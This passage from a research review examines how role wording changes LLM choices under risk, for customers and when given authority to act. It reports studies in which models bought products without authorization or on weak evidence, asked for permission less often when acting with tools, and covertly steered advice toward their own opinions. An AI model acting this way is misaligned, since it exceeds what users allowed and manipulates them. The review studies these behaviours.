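According to Guler and colleagues, viewpoint affects the launch decision through guilt. The order of the questions makes this doubtful. GPT answered all of them in one reply, with the launch questions first, so it had already written its launch ratings before it rated its guilt. The launch ratings may therefore have shaped the guilt ratings, rather than the reverse.

The wording of the roles is also a problem here, because both prompts identify the model as an AI. Guler and colleagues present the change as one from "You work for" the company to "You are an LLM used by" it, but the human prompt later tells GPT that it is a large language model and asks it to "think LIKE a human who had full responsibility" for the schedule. The AI prompt asks it to support a product manager who had that responsibility. The prompts therefore differ in whether the model imitates a person and in whether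 it decides or advises.

It is also unclear whether GPT did better in the AI role. Lee and colleagues studied taking the victim's viewpoint as a way to stop managers from clinging to a launch date. This remedy worked less well in the AI role, where GPT was more willing to expose customers to the risk after imagining itself as one of them. That could be resisting an emotional bias or neglecting the customers, depending on how serious the flaw is.

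### Continuing a risky project

The third experiment comes closest to isolating the effect of identity. GPT-4 acted either as a senior vice president at an insurance company or as an "advanced AI Decision Support System", and both prompts made it responsible for the success of a pension project with an expected revenue of €60 million. An internal auditor warned of a two-thirds chance of reliability problems in the first month and advised changing course. GPT-4 answered on a scale from 1 (definitely redirect the project) to 7 (definitely continue).

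Guler and colleagues varied how much control the decision maker had over the computer systems, and whether the auditor was a trusted partner or an opponent. They also wrote a short and a long version of each role. They ran each combination ten times, for a total of 160 decisions.

| Average rating for continuing | AI role | Human role |
|---|---|---|
| Low control | 2.0 | 1.8 |
| High control | 4.3 | 5.8 |

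On average, GPT-4 favored continuing by 0.59 points more in the human role than in the AI role. It was bolder in the human role when control was high, favoring continuing by 1.43 points more, but slightly more cautious when control was low, favoring it by 0.25 points less. Its choices therefore varied more with the level of control in the human role.

The auditor's standing had smaller effects. When the warning came from an opponent, the model in the human role favored continuing by 0.50 points more. This is the "deaf effect" that Nuijten and colleagues had studied, in which people ignore a warning because they distrust the messenger. In the AI role, the model favored continuing by 0.33 points less when the warning came from an opponent.

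Of the three experiments, this one is the best evidence for the hypothesis, but the result with high control has another possible explanation. In the high-control prompt, the owners of the systems report directly to "you" and their specialists are close at hand. This arrangement is less believable for software than for a vice president, so GPT-4 may have given the control less weight in the AI role.

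Guler and colleagues also treat redirecting the project as the right answer, but the scenario doesn't establish that it is. The company earns nothing if the system is unreliable or late. Continuing offers perhaps a one-in-three chance of €60 million, and the scenario doesn't include the chance that a redirected project would be ready in time. Someone with direct control over the systems also has good reason to continue, because they can fix problems as they arise. Some of the apparent human bias may therefore be a reasonable response to better odds.

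### How much 880 responses can show

The 880 responses are repeated answers to 36 scenarios (16 for phishing, 4 for the product launch and 16 for the pension project). Guler and colleagues justify running each scenario ten times by saying that GPT's answers hardly vary in controlled settings. Ten runs may be enough to learn how a model answers one prompt, but they don't measure wording noise, the variation in a model's choices across prompts that mean the same thing. If "You are a student at a University" gives a rating of 7.9, "You are an undergraduate" might give 7.4 or 8.6, and more runs of the original sentence would not show that difference.

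The pension project provides some evidence of how much wording matters, because it is the only experiment with two versions of each role. On average, the longer version made almost no difference. According to Guler and colleagues' breakdown, though, the level of detail affected decisions in the human role, while those in the AI role remained stable. They also stress that slight changes in a prompt can markedly alter GPT's decisions. This is a finding about roles, but it is equally a reason to doubt a result from one wording.

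The experiments also lack a neutral condition, in which GPT gets the task but no role, so we can't tell whether the human role added bias or the AI role removed it. To avoid the bias, a developer would only need to leave out the human role in the first case, but would have to include the AI role in the second.

### Tests on newer models

Recent studies more often vary how human the assigned role is than compare a human role with an AI role. The closest to such a comparison is *Predicting Biased Human Decision-Making with Large Language Models in Conversational Settings* (2026), which compares 1,648 people with seven models, including GPT-5. People and models chatted and then faced one of six choice problems. Three of these test framing, and three test status quo bias, the tendency to stick with an option because it is the current one. Each model answered under three role instructions. The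 first called the model "a participant in a research study". The second called it "a human participant" and asked it to answer as naturally as in everyday life. The third also gave it the role of a human participant, but told it to be "highly susceptible to cognitive biases" and to avoid overthinking.

Each problem followed a simple conversation in one test and a demanding one in another, making twelve tests. People showed a clear bias in six of them. The table counts the tests in which a model matched people, meaning that both showed a bias or neither did. A model that was always biased or never biased would therefore match people in six tests.

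| Matches with people, out of 12 | Participant | Human participant | Human told to be biased |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 10 | 9 | 8 |
| GPT-4.1 | 9 | 9 | 7 |
| GPT-5-mini | 8 | 7 | 8 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 8 | 7 | 8 |
| Qwen3 | 7 | 8 | 6 |
| Llama 4 | 5 | 7 | 7 |
| GPT-5 | 4 | 5 | 8 |

Adding "human" brought three models closer to people, moved three further away and left one unchanged. Most of these changes amounted to a difference of one test. The study also reports the size of each bias for GPT-4.1. Compared with "participant", "human participant" made the bias smaller in eight of the twelve tests, larger in one and practically unchanged in three. This is close to a null result for the hypothesis and, if anything, evidence against it. The comparison is a weak one, though, because the "participant" prompt already implied a person by giving an age, a sex and a country of residence.

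GPT-5 fits the hypothesis better. In *Emulating Aggregate Human Choice Behavior and Biases with GPT Conversational Agents* (2026), a companion study limited to status quo bias, the share of GPT-5's biases that people also had rose from 0 to 0.50 to 0.67 as the instructions told it to act more like a human. But a model that was biased in every test would also score 0.67, and the other three models in that study all fell to 0.67 when told to be biased.

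The instruction to be biased produced the caricature described earlier. People showed almost no status quo bias when choosing between investment portfolios, with an effect of 0.08 on a scale where 0 means no effect and about 3.1 means a complete reversal of choices. GPT-4.1's effect was 0.15 as a participant and 2.77 when told to be biased. On a framing problem where the model was already too biased, the same instruction reduced the effect from 2.22 to 0.35.

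GPT-4.1 was biased even without a human role. When it received only the choice problem, with no role, personal details or conversation, it matched people in nine of twelve tests. GPT-4.1-mini matched them in only four under the same conditions, so the two models behave differently by default even though they are closely related.

How the prompt describes a person's reasoning may matter more than whether it describes a person. Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Economics of AI*, gave twelve older models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, classic questions about preferences and beliefs. Telling the models to think of themselves as a "rational investor" who uses expected utility raised the share of rational answers to the preference questions by 4.3 percentage points, while telling them to be a "real-world retail investor" lowered it by 3.9 points. The models also reported analytical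 thinking more often in the rational role and less often in the retail one. Guler and colleagues expected this contrast between an AI and a human, but both roles here are human.

Mentioning a bias in a prompt can also produce it. Bini and colleagues added a summary of the best-known human errors in decisions under risk to the rational investor prompt, and told the models to avoid them. On the three questions they tested, the share of rational answers fell by about 29 percentage points. Bose (2026), in *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, found something similar in gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI. With an ordinary task description, the model chose a sure option almost equally often whether the question was worded in terms of gains or losses, a difference of 2 points. When the system prompt named the framing experiment, the difference was 62 points, and on an invented scenario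 it was 79. The difference among people is about 50 points.

Prompts that tell a model to act as a human, including several of those above, often make it a participant in a study. The model may then recognize the experiment and give the expected result, which would look like a bias caused by the human role. Recognition can't explain everything, because the sunk cost effect, a well-known bias, did not appear in Bose's tests. Earlier spending did not make the model continue a failing project, whether or not the prompt named the effect and whether the model had no persona, an agreeable one or a disagreeable one. However, the scenarios stated that abandoning the project was more cost-effective, which made the right answer easy to find.

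The framing result for gpt-oss-120b doesn't hold for models in general. Chandramouli and Gernand (2026), in *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models*, collected 11,519 choices from models including GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 4 Maverick. Each of the four scenarios had its original wording, a mirrored version and two paraphrases, which make it possible to check that one particular wording didn't cause the effect. When the models had no further information about the options, all six chose the safe one less often under loss wording, by between 27 and 79 points. With differences this large, a role instruction could increase or reduce the bias substantially.

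None of these experiments repeats the swap that Guler and colleagues made, so they can't show whether its effect has shrunk since 2023. *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026) tells twelve open-weight models that they are AI assistants in a group with other AIs and humans, and compares their answers with a baseline that mentions no identity. The 2023 experiments had no such baseline. But to avoid role-play, the study gives each model only its true identity, so it can't compare the AI role with a human one.

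## Choosing for oneself or for a customer

The portfolio prompts asked for what "you like most" or what "the customer likes most", without describing either one's tastes. The effect of switching from "you" to "the customer" therefore depends on what the model assumes each one likes.

### What "you like most" can mean to a model

A person can answer this question by consulting their own taste. A language model might imitate a human's taste, as the instruction to act as a human suggests. It might also follow its own tendencies from training, or compute a standard optimum, which for a gamble usually means the highest average payoff.

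These readings can lead to very different choices. In *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors*, Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026) had models choose between an even chance of 20 tokens or nothing and a sure amount of 5 to 15 tokens. (Tokens here are points in a game, not pieces of words.) A chooser's certainty equivalent is the sure amount at which it switches from the gamble to the safe option. A model that compares average payoffs should switch at 10 tokens. A person with a risk aversion (ρ) of 0.6, close to the median for people in the 2024 experiment, would accept as little as 3.5 tokens, if tokens counted like dollars. A model following a tendency from training could switch at any amount.

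The switching points of OpenAI's full-size models have moved towards the average, from 7.57 tokens for GPT-4.1 to 9.29 for GPT-5.1 and 9.49 for GPT-5.6. Because the sure amounts rose in whole tokens, a chooser that looks only at averages and takes the safe option in a tie would switch at 9.5. Mikaelson and colleagues suggest that newer models increasingly solve such problems by calculating expected value. Older models also came closer to 10 when they saw all the sure amounts together or reasoned before answering, both of which make the calculation easier. The bold investment advice GPT-5 gave when it had no customer data also fits this explanation.

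Claude Opus 5 fits it less well. In one scenario, it could make 14 of every 100 decisions without human review, or take a gamble with equal chances of 80 or 10. It chose the guaranteed 14 and explained that it did not value independent decisions for their own sake. That preference is not typical of humans, and the gamble has a higher average, so the choice most likely reflects a tendency from training. Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-5.6 calculated that the gamble would average 45 decisions and chose it over a guaranteed 34. A model's explanation may not reflect what caused its choice, but the models' choices differ in the same way as their explanations.

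*Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes* (2026) proposes that models acquire risk attitudes from human accounts of decisions and from human feedback during training. A model's attitude may still differ from that of the people it learned from, and so may its imitation of them, because it can only imitate its own idea of a human. In *Can Large Language Models Capture Human Risk Preferences?* (2025), two models simulated the lottery choices of people in Sydney, Dhaka, Hong Kong and Nanjing, and both were more risk averse than the people.

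### Why the two instructions might coincide

Suppose the recommender knows nothing about the customer. There is then a simple argument that the two instructions pose the same problem:

1. The model has to supply the missing taste in both roles.
2. A "human decision maker" with no age, income or history could be anyone. The best guess at what this person likes is what a typical person likes.
3. A customer about whom the model knows nothing could also be anyone, so the best guess is again what a typical person likes.
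4. The model has one idea of the typical person and uses it in both roles.
5. The options are the same in both roles, so the model should make nearly the same choices.

The argument would explain why GPT-4's portfolios differed so little between the two roles, and it holds even if the model guesses wrong about how cautious people are. For example, a model that believes people are far more cautious than they are will be too cautious in both roles.

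The same conclusion can follow without any guess about typical people. A model that maximizes the average payoff for itself may also do so for a customer. *Deciding for others as a neutral party recruits risk-neutral perspective-taking*, a study of people, suggests that expected value may be the easiest criterion to justify when the chooser doesn't know what the others prefer. A model might also project its own tendencies onto the customer. *Advising or Convincing?* (2026) reports that language models covertly steer advice towards their own opinions on questions with no correct answer, such as which of two technologies a small team should build on.

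The choices differ when a model fills in the missing information differently in the two roles. If it calculates when choosing for itself but guesses at a typical person's taste when choosing for the customer, it might require 10 tokens for itself and accept 3.5 for the customer. Premise 2 is the weak point here, because a model told to act as a human may still take "you" to mean itself.

Premises 2 and 3 also obscure the difference between imitating a typical person and choosing for one. Suppose that 60% of people prefer film A and 40% prefer film B. A model that imitates people realistically would pick A in 60% of sessions. A model that picks a film for a stranger should pick A every time, which would be right 60% of the time. Picking A in only 60% of sessions would be right 52% of the time. The same estimate of people's preferences therefore leads to more varied choices when the model acts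 as a human.

### How people choose for others

People don't always choose for others as they choose for themselves, and a model trained on human text could have learned the difference. *Do our risk preferences change when we make decisions for others?* (Batteux, Ferguson and Tunney, 2019) combined the results of 49 studies, with 7,576 participants in total. The table gives the average difference in risk-taking, measured in standard deviations. Researchers usually call a difference of 0.2 small and 0.5 medium. A positive number means people took more risk for someone else than for themselves.

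| Type of decision | Difference | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| All studies | 0.01 | −0.09 to 0.11 |
| Relationships | 0.55 | 0.29 to 0.82 |
| Medical | −0.27 | −0.43 to −0.11 |
| Financial, all | 0.01 | −0.10 to 0.12 |
| Financial, gains only | 0.16 | 0.00 to 0.33 |
| Financial, losses only | −0.26 | −0.51 to −0.02 |

People are usually cautious about gains and risk-seeking about losses, but both tendencies seem to weaken when they make financial decisions for others. There is no general tendency to be more careful with other people's outcomes. Batteux and colleagues had predicted the move towards risk neutrality, on the theory that risk provokes less emotion when someone else bears it.

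The portfolio task involves only gains, and in such tasks people seem to take slightly more risk for others than for themselves, although the evidence is borderline. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were both more cautious as recommenders, so this effect, if real, is unlikely to come from imitating how people choose for others. The comparison is imperfect because the review covers choices made for someone else but excludes advice, and almost all the financial studies involved small sums.

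Fear of blame is a possible reason for extra caution. According to *Self-Other Differences in Decision-Making under Risk*, people who choose for others risk being blamed for bad outcomes, which should make them prefer sure gains. A model has no reputation to protect in the same way, but developers train models to be careful with users, which could have a similar effect.

### A direct test on nine models

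Mikaelson and colleagues had nine models choose between gambles and sure amounts of tokens for themselves, for a human or for another AI. The gambles were the same in all three cases. When choosing for someone else, the models had to estimate what the recipient would prefer. The table gives the certainty equivalents. As before, about 9.5 means that a model chooses by average payoff alone, and lower numbers mean more caution.

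| Model | For itself | For another AI | For a human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 9.60 | 9.18 | 7.76 |
| GLM-5.2 | 9.50 | 9.58 | 8.34 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 9.10 | 9.48 | 7.98 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 10.44 | 9.86 | 9.58 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 9.50 | 9.50 | 9.10 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 9.64 | 9.50 | 9.46 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 9.50 | 9.50 | 9.48 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 9.50 | 9.50 | 9.50 |
| Qwen3-8B | 9.50 | 9.58 | 9.50 |

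The top five models were reliably more cautious when choosing for a human than for themselves. The other four showed no reliable difference between the two instructions in this task, probably because they calculate averages whoever benefits.

The column for another AI helps to explain the caution of the top five, which depends more on the beneficiary being a person than on the model choosing for someone else. GLM and Gemini were no more cautious for another AI than for themselves, and Opus 5 was slightly bolder. Kimi was more cautious for another AI, but that accounts for only about 0.4 of the 1.8-token difference between its choices for itself and for a human. Llama is the only model for which choosing for someone else accounts for most of the change. The models may be predicting, correctly, that people dislike risk.

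Some of these differences are small for a test in which the sure amounts rose in steps of one token. Only Kimi, GLM and Opus 5 shifted by more than one step. In a related test, rephrasing the task without changing its content moved Opus 5's certainty equivalent by up to 0.86 tokens, even with the most extreme fifth of the results left out. Its shift of 1.1 tokens between itself and a human is only a little larger.

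Models can choose differently for a human than for themselves when tokens are worth money, even if they don't when tokens are worthless. In one condition, each token was worth $10 to the human. DeepSeek's certainty equivalent was 0.53 lower in this condition than when it chose for itself with worthless tokens, and Sonnet's was 0.27 lower, while GPT-5.6's did not change. This comparison changes both the stakes and the beneficiary.

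GPT-5.6 does take people into account in some settings, however. In a more realistic scenario, each model managed teachers' retirement savings and chose between a steady return and an even chance of earning 12% or 2% a year. GPT-5.6, Gemini and Opus 5 were all strongly risk averse. In one reply, Opus 5 cited its duty to beneficiaries who "did not consent" to the risk. But GPT-5.6 and Gemini stayed close to neutral in the other scenarios with human beneficiaries, such as those about crops, schools and medical treatment. Their caution with the retirement fund therefore probably has as much to do with what they have learned about prudent investing as with serving someone.

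This is the best evidence so far on the effect of the beneficiary, but the models chose for themselves as AI systems, not as humans as in the portfolio prompts. A model that distinguishes between its own tokens and a person's might still treat "you", in the role of a human, and "the customer" alike.

### Choosing a hotel room for a stranger

Reusens, Goethals and colleagues (2026), in *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?*, studied how three models weigh features against price when choosing for a user. They began each prompt by telling the model that it was an assistant and that the user relied on it to make all their decisions. They then asked it to choose between two hotel rooms and reply with a single letter.

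The rooms differed in view, floor, club access, minibar, smartphone, cancellation terms and a price from 1,600 to 3,200 Hong Kong dollars (HK$) a night. There are 480 possible combinations, which the researchers paired at random into 240 choices. They fitted a logit choice model to the answers and calculated the willingness to pay for each feature, which is the price increase that exactly offsets it:

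$$\text{WTP}_k=-\frac{\beta_k}{\beta_{\text{price}}}$$

Here β<sub>k</sub> is the utility that feature *k* adds, and β<sub>price</sub> is the change in utility when the price rises by one dollar, which is normally negative. If club access adds 2 units of utility and each HK$100 increase in price removes 0.5, the willingness to pay for club access is HK$400.

The table shows the results when the model had no information about the user, averaged over two runs with the rooms in opposite orders. The last column comes from a 2015 study of guests at a Hong Kong hotel. Reusens and colleagues also took the features from that study.

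| HK$ per night | Llama 3.3 70B | GPT-4o | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Hotel guests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Club access | 1,701 | 1,411 | 787 | 437 |
| Free cancellation | 1,425 | 730 | 421 | 122 |
| Smartphone | 1,273 | 378 | 159 | 164 |
| Wine and beer in the minibar | 421 | 258 | 161 | 226 |
| Harbor view | 352 | 240 | 252 | 771 |
| One floor higher | 18 | 7 | 11 | 22 |

All three models put the most weight on club access, followed by free cancellation. The hotel's guests valued the view most, and free cancellation less than any other feature except a single extra floor. If the models were predicting a typical guest's preferences, they did so poorly, though a 2015 survey of one hotel's guests is only a rough standard. The weight on free cancellation might also reflect caution, since an assistant that doesn't know the user's plans has good reason to keep the booking refundable.

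Testing that explanation would require the model to choose a room for itself, but in every condition of the study it is an assistant deciding for a user. One paraphrase describes the rooms with phrases such as "You'll enjoy a free mini bar", but it keeps the instruction to decide for the user. The study therefore measures only the models' default trade-offs when choosing for a stranger.

The study does show how quickly the defaults give way once the model knows something about the user. In one condition, the user was a business traveler whose company was paying for everything and wanted the stay to be as comfortable as possible. In another, the user was a student who wanted to travel as cheaply as possible. As a measure of how far the models moved, their willingness to pay for club access was:

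| HK$ per night | No information | Business traveler | Student |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 1,874 | 9,746 | −190 |
| GPT-4o | 1,349 | 12,730 | 160 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 849 | 92,562 | Always took the cheapest room |
| Hotel guests | 437 | 513 | 411 (leisure travelers) |

(The figures without information differ from the previous table because they come from one run instead of two.)

The enormous figures arise because the formula divides by the weight on price, which is close to zero when price barely affects a model's choices. They are not real prices, since no two rooms differed by more than HK$1,600. Price had in effect no influence on Gemini's choices for the business traveler, but it alone determined them for the student. GPT-4o and Llama also chose the cheaper room for the student in more than 95% of cases. Among real guests, business travelers would pay only about 25% more for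 club access than leisure travelers would. The descriptions partly explain the models' behavior, because "as comfortable as possible" and "as budget-friendly as possible" nearly state an objective.

Showing the models a user's past choices had similar effects. After three examples of the user taking the more expensive room, willingness to pay for club access rose to between 6 and 10 times its default. Three examples of the user taking the cheaper room lowered it in all the models. A single example of the cheaper choice lowered it in Llama and Gemini but raised it slightly in GPT-4o. When Gemini received both the business description and three expensive examples, it began to prefer higher prices in themselves, and the formula no longer gave meaningful results.

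The models' willingness to pay also depended on how the room was described. Without the phrase about breakfast and evening cocktails in the panoramic restaurant, their willingness to pay for club access fell to about half. A longer description of the view, with famous people's boats and sunsets over the water, almost doubled the view's value for Gemini and more than quadrupled it for the other two models.

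### How much a description of the buyer changes

The argument that the two instructions coincide applies only when the prompt doesn't describe the buyer, and prompts for real recommendation systems often do. In *Persona Conditioning of Brand Recommendations in Retrieval-Augmented Commercial Chat*, Jack, Lehman and colleagues (2026), who all work at the company Unusual, measured how much a short description changes the models' recommendations. They put sentences such as "I'm a…", completed with one of ten kinds of buyer, before requests like "best CRM software" (programs for managing customer relations), and collected 2,000 answers from GPT-5.4-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

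The researchers compared the sets of recommended brands by dividing the number of brands in both sets by the number in either. Two sets of five brands with three in common would score 3/7, or 0.43. Sets for the same buyer scored between 0.42 and 0.51 on average, so the models were far from consistent even when nothing changed. Sets for different buyers scored between 0.22 and 0.35. The best-known brands mostly stayed in the sets, while up to 75% of the mid-market brands changed with the buyer.

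A good salesperson would do some of this too, since a one-person business and a large corporation need different software. Jack and colleagues had no standard for which recommendations suited which buyer, so they can't say how much of the change was an improvement.

In financial advice, where regulators do set a standard of suitability, models seem to rely on too little of the client's description. *One Size Fits None* (2026) found that models acting as advisers based their allocations mainly on the client's stated risk tolerance. They made little use of age, income, time horizon or the need for ready cash, which determine how much risk a client can afford. *Same Person, Different Advice* (2026) cites an earlier study in which models' advice responded to stated risk tolerance about three times as strongly as human advisers' did. In the hotel results too, one prominent fact about the customer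 almost replaced the model's own trade-offs.

### Popular choices for unknown users

If a model assumes that a stranger has typical tastes, it should choose popular options for them. Matz, Klugescheid and colleagues (2025) tested this in *The Basic B**** Effect*. They took pairs of Facebook pages that a user already followed and asked GPT-4o which one it would recommend, using 50 pairs for each of 1,000 users. Because the user liked both pages, a random pick served as the baseline.

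GPT-4o favored the more popular page. Without information about the user, its choices were 0.21 standard deviations less distinctive than the baseline. When it was given the user's age, gender, ten other pages and a summary of their posts, the difference shrank to 0.08.

In a second study, 348 people chose 10 to 15 films, books or podcasts from a list of 150, and two AI agents chose the same number for them. The agent with no information about the person picked much more popular items than the person did, by 2.2 standard deviations. The agent with a summary of the person's ChatGPT history picked less popular items than the person did, by 0.74 standard deviations, and chose from a narrower range of topics. As in the hotel study, the model seems to have exaggerated the information it had about the user.

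The agents without information gave strangers what most people like, as premise 3 predicts. This supports only half of the argument, because Matz and colleagues did not ask the models to pick films for themselves or as a human. A model asked for its own favorites might name the same popular films.

### What people consider proper

A model might also choose differently for someone else because people hold it to a different standard and its training reflects that standard. Niszczota and Antoniou (2026), in *Do people expect different behavior from large language models*, asked 1,153 people in Britain to rate ways of dividing £10 with a stranger who has no say. Half rated the divisions when a person made the decision, and half when a language model made it on that person's behalf. The researchers paid a bonus for matching the most common rating, to discourage purely personal opinions.

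People considered an equal split the most appropriate in both cases. But they rated 8 of the 11 possible divisions, including the equal split, as less appropriate when the model made them. The difference was largest for keeping £6 and giving away £4, at about 0.21 on a scale from −1 to 1. On average, ratings dropped more for divisions that favored the person the model served than for those that favored the stranger.

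In a second experiment, with 1,505 Americans, the stranger could reject the offer, which left both sides with nothing. People thought it just as appropriate for a model to reject an offer on someone's behalf as for the person to do so. Their objection is therefore more to a model pursuing its user's advantage at someone else's expense than to models making decisions about money in general. A developer who tells a model to choose whatever the customer likes most may be asking it to pursue the customer's advantage at other people's expense.

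## Recommending and deciding

A model that serves a customer can recommend a pair of shoes or buy the pair for the customer. Only the model's authority differs between the two cases. Its identity, the beneficiary and the facts about the shoes are the same. The portfolio experiment can't isolate the effect of authority, because its two roles also differed in other ways.

A model with a fixed objective should favor the same shoes whether it recommends or buys them, because which shoes suit the customer best doesn't depend on who places the order. But a model that buys bears more of the responsibility for a mistake, since a customer can ignore a bad recommendation, while nobody checks an order before the model places it. The model also has to choose between going ahead and asking the customer first, and someone who hands over a purchase usually expects the model to finish it, which counts against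 asking.

### How one ranking can lead to different actions

Suppose a model estimates an 80% chance that shoe A will fit the customer and a 60% chance that shoe B will. A shoe that fits is worth $50 more to the customer than it costs. If the shoe doesn't fit, the customer loses $30 if the sale is final, or $8 in shipping if the shop takes returns. If the model asks first, the customer will turn down a bad fit, but answering takes $5 worth of their time and attention.

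Buying shoe A in a final sale is then worth 0.8 × $50 − 0.2 × $30 = $34 on average, and asking first is worth 0.8 × $50 − $5 = $35. In general, the model should buy without asking when

$$(1-p)\,L<c$$

where *p* is the chance of a good fit, *L* the loss from a bad one and *c* the cost of asking.

| Situation | Buying A at once | Asking about A first | Best action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final sale | $34.00 | $35.00 | Ask |
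| The shop takes returns | $38.40 | $35.00 | Buy |
| Final sale, and an interruption costs the customer $10 | $34.00 | $30.00 | Buy |

As an adviser, the model recommends A in all three situations. When it has the authority to buy, it asks the user in the first situation and buys A in the other two. Its objective and its ranking of the shoes stay the same throughout, and only its willingness to commit to a purchase changes.

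Having the authority to buy, rather than only recommend, can also change which option ranks first without changing the objective. Suppose shoe A is on final sale, while shoe C has a 75% chance of fitting and can be returned. An adviser can rely on the customer to reject a bad fit, so A is worth $40 and C $37.50. A buyer that can't ask the customer has to subtract the expected loss from a bad fit, which makes A worth $34 and C $35.50. The adviser should recommend A and the buyer should order C, although both have the same objective for the same customer. So a different ranking in the two roles doesn't prove that the model's objective has changed.

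### Automatic purchases

In *Preference Is Not Permission*, Shimizu, HtaungKham and Fan (2026) tested how far sixteen models would go with a purchase on a shopper's behalf. They based their fashion cases on real Amazon customers with a recurring concern, such as fit or comfort. Each case offered a single product. In the base case, everything favored buying: the product matched the shopper's taste, the product information resolved the concern, the price was normal and the shop took returns. Most other cases changed one of these facts.

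The model could recommend the product, shortlist it, put it in the cart, go to checkout or buy it. It could also look for more information, ask the shopper or stop. Shimizu and colleagues counted putting the product in the cart, going to checkout and buying as commitments. In their main run, 97% of commitments reached checkout or purchase.

In the main system prompt, they told the models that the user had delegated the purchase and wanted it completed. They chose this prompt because an advisory one, which asks the model to "suggest an option", leads it only to recommend. They report no separate figures for the advisory prompt, and the contrast is close to true by definition, since a model that follows an instruction to suggest will only suggest. Besides granting authority, the delegating prompt discourages the model from contacting the user and defines a mere recommendation as an unfinished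 task.

In a second, more informative test, Shimizu and colleagues kept the system prompt neutral and varied only the shopper's standing instruction, in five steps. The table gives the share of fashion cases in which the models committed. The evidence was weak when reviews disagreed about the shopper's concern or the product information didn't cover it.

| Standing instruction, in brief | Everything favorable | Weak evidence |
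|---|---|---|
| Buy only if confident, and ask if in any doubt | 34% | 0% |
| Buy if it clearly fits, and check when unsure | 63% | 0% |
| Complete the purchase of a suitable item | 94% | 22% |
| Buy the best match without checking back if it looks suitable | 97% | 35% |
| Buy the best match and don't bother checking | 97% | 36% |

All five instructions allow the model to buy. In the favorable case, the largest increases come from relaxing and then dropping the request to check with the shopper, while telling the model not to check adds only three points. Rewording an instruction has too small an effect to explain this pattern. Across 24 paraphrases of the fourth instruction, the rate at which the typical model committed on weak evidence had a standard deviation of about 4 points.

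The experiment shows that a model can commit to a product even after labeling the evidence for it as missing or conflicting. This happened in 60% of the commitments on weak evidence. A poor match with the shopper's taste also had little effect, and the models still committed in 89% of such cases. But they almost never bought a product that cost 20% more than the shopper's stated maximum. Because each case offered only one product, the experiment can't show whether authority changes how a model ranks products.

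Shimizu and colleagues asked fifteen annotators to imagine themselves as the shopper and choose the furthest step they would let the AI take. Even when all conditions were favorable, only 26 of 63 answers allowed an automatic purchase, while 33 required confirmation and 4 ruled out buying. The annotators often disagreed, so no single instruction would suit them all. When the researchers gave the models a short list of rules fitted to one annotator's answers, the share of unauthorized cases in which the models bought anyway fell by 35 percentage points on average. The rules came from the same cases the models then faced, so the test measures whether models follow a policy, but not whether the policy would work for new purchases.

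### Judging an action and taking it

A model's judgment about whether to ask the user may also differ from what it does when it has tools. In *DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026), ten models judged proposed actions in 48 scenarios, such as moving a file to the trash or deleting it permanently. They could choose to act, ask for permission, request a missing fact or refuse. They then received the same scenarios as tasks to carry out with simulated tools. All ten asked the user less often when carrying out the tasks, and one model's rate fell from 47.5% to 4.2%.

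The two settings differ in more than authority. When acting, the models no longer saw the proposed action and had to work out their own tool calls. Even when the models only judged, the format of the question affected their answers. Across five equivalent formats, the share of cases in which GPT-OSS-20B chose to act varied by 52.5 percentage points, compared with 4.2 for Claude Opus 4.8.

Pochampally distinguishes asking for a fact ("Which of the two reports do you mean?") from asking for permission ("May I delete this file permanently?"). An adviser may need the fact as much as a decider does, but only the decider needs permission to delete the file. If having the authority to act changes how often a model asks, the change should therefore appear mainly in requests for permission. A model that also asks for fewer facts when it acts may be trying to finish the task regardless of what it still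 needs to know.

### Who settles a conflict between two people

The shopping study varied how freely a model could act. Du (2026), in *Who Chooses How Preferences Are Aggregated?*, varied something less visible, namely who may decide how to combine the preferences of two people who want different things. Each case listed both people's ratings of five options, as in this example:

| | A | B | C | D | E |
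|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First person | 0 | 4 | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| Second person | 4 | 2 | 9 | 4 | 2 |
| Total | 4 | 6 | **10** | 8 | 4 |
| Lower of the two ratings | 0 | 2 | 1 | **4** | 2 |

One established rule is to pick the option with the highest total rating, which is C. Another, called least misery, is to pick the option whose lower rating is highest, which is D. The ratings don't determine which rule is right, so picking an option also means choosing how to weigh the two people's interests.

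Du used 1,200 cases in which the two rules disagree (half with artificial ratings and half with real film ratings) and 800 control cases. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5 and Qwen 3.6 Plus answered each case under three prompts. The first contained only a request for a joint recommendation. In the second, the users kept the decision about how to trade off their preferences and told the model to consult them if reasonable approaches led to different options. In the third, they let the model choose a reasonable approach and asked it to explain it briefly.

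When the users kept the choice, the models picked a winner in only one of 3,600 responses to the conflicting cases. Almost every time, they explained which approach would lead to which option and asked the users to decide. When the users delegated the choice, the models picked a winner every time. This difference mostly shows that the models follow instructions, because the prompt that left the choice to the users also told the models to consult them. Even under that prompt, when both people had the same favorite, the models recommended it in 83% to 100% of cases.

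With the plain request, which includes no instructions about authority, the models picked a winner in 93% to 98% of the conflicting cases. By default, then, they behave almost as if they had been given authority.

Delegation therefore raised the rate at which the models committed to an option by only a few points, but it changed which option they chose. The next table gives the share of choices that followed the highest total, counting only cases where the model picked one of the two rules' winners under both prompts.

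| Choices with the highest total | Plain request | Delegated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, artificial ratings | 95.5% | 81.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, film ratings | 55.6% | 58.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 5, artificial ratings | 45.1% | 53.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5, film ratings | 26.9% | 40.1% |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus, artificial ratings | 58.9% | 81.3% |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus, film ratings | 60.9% | 85.9% |

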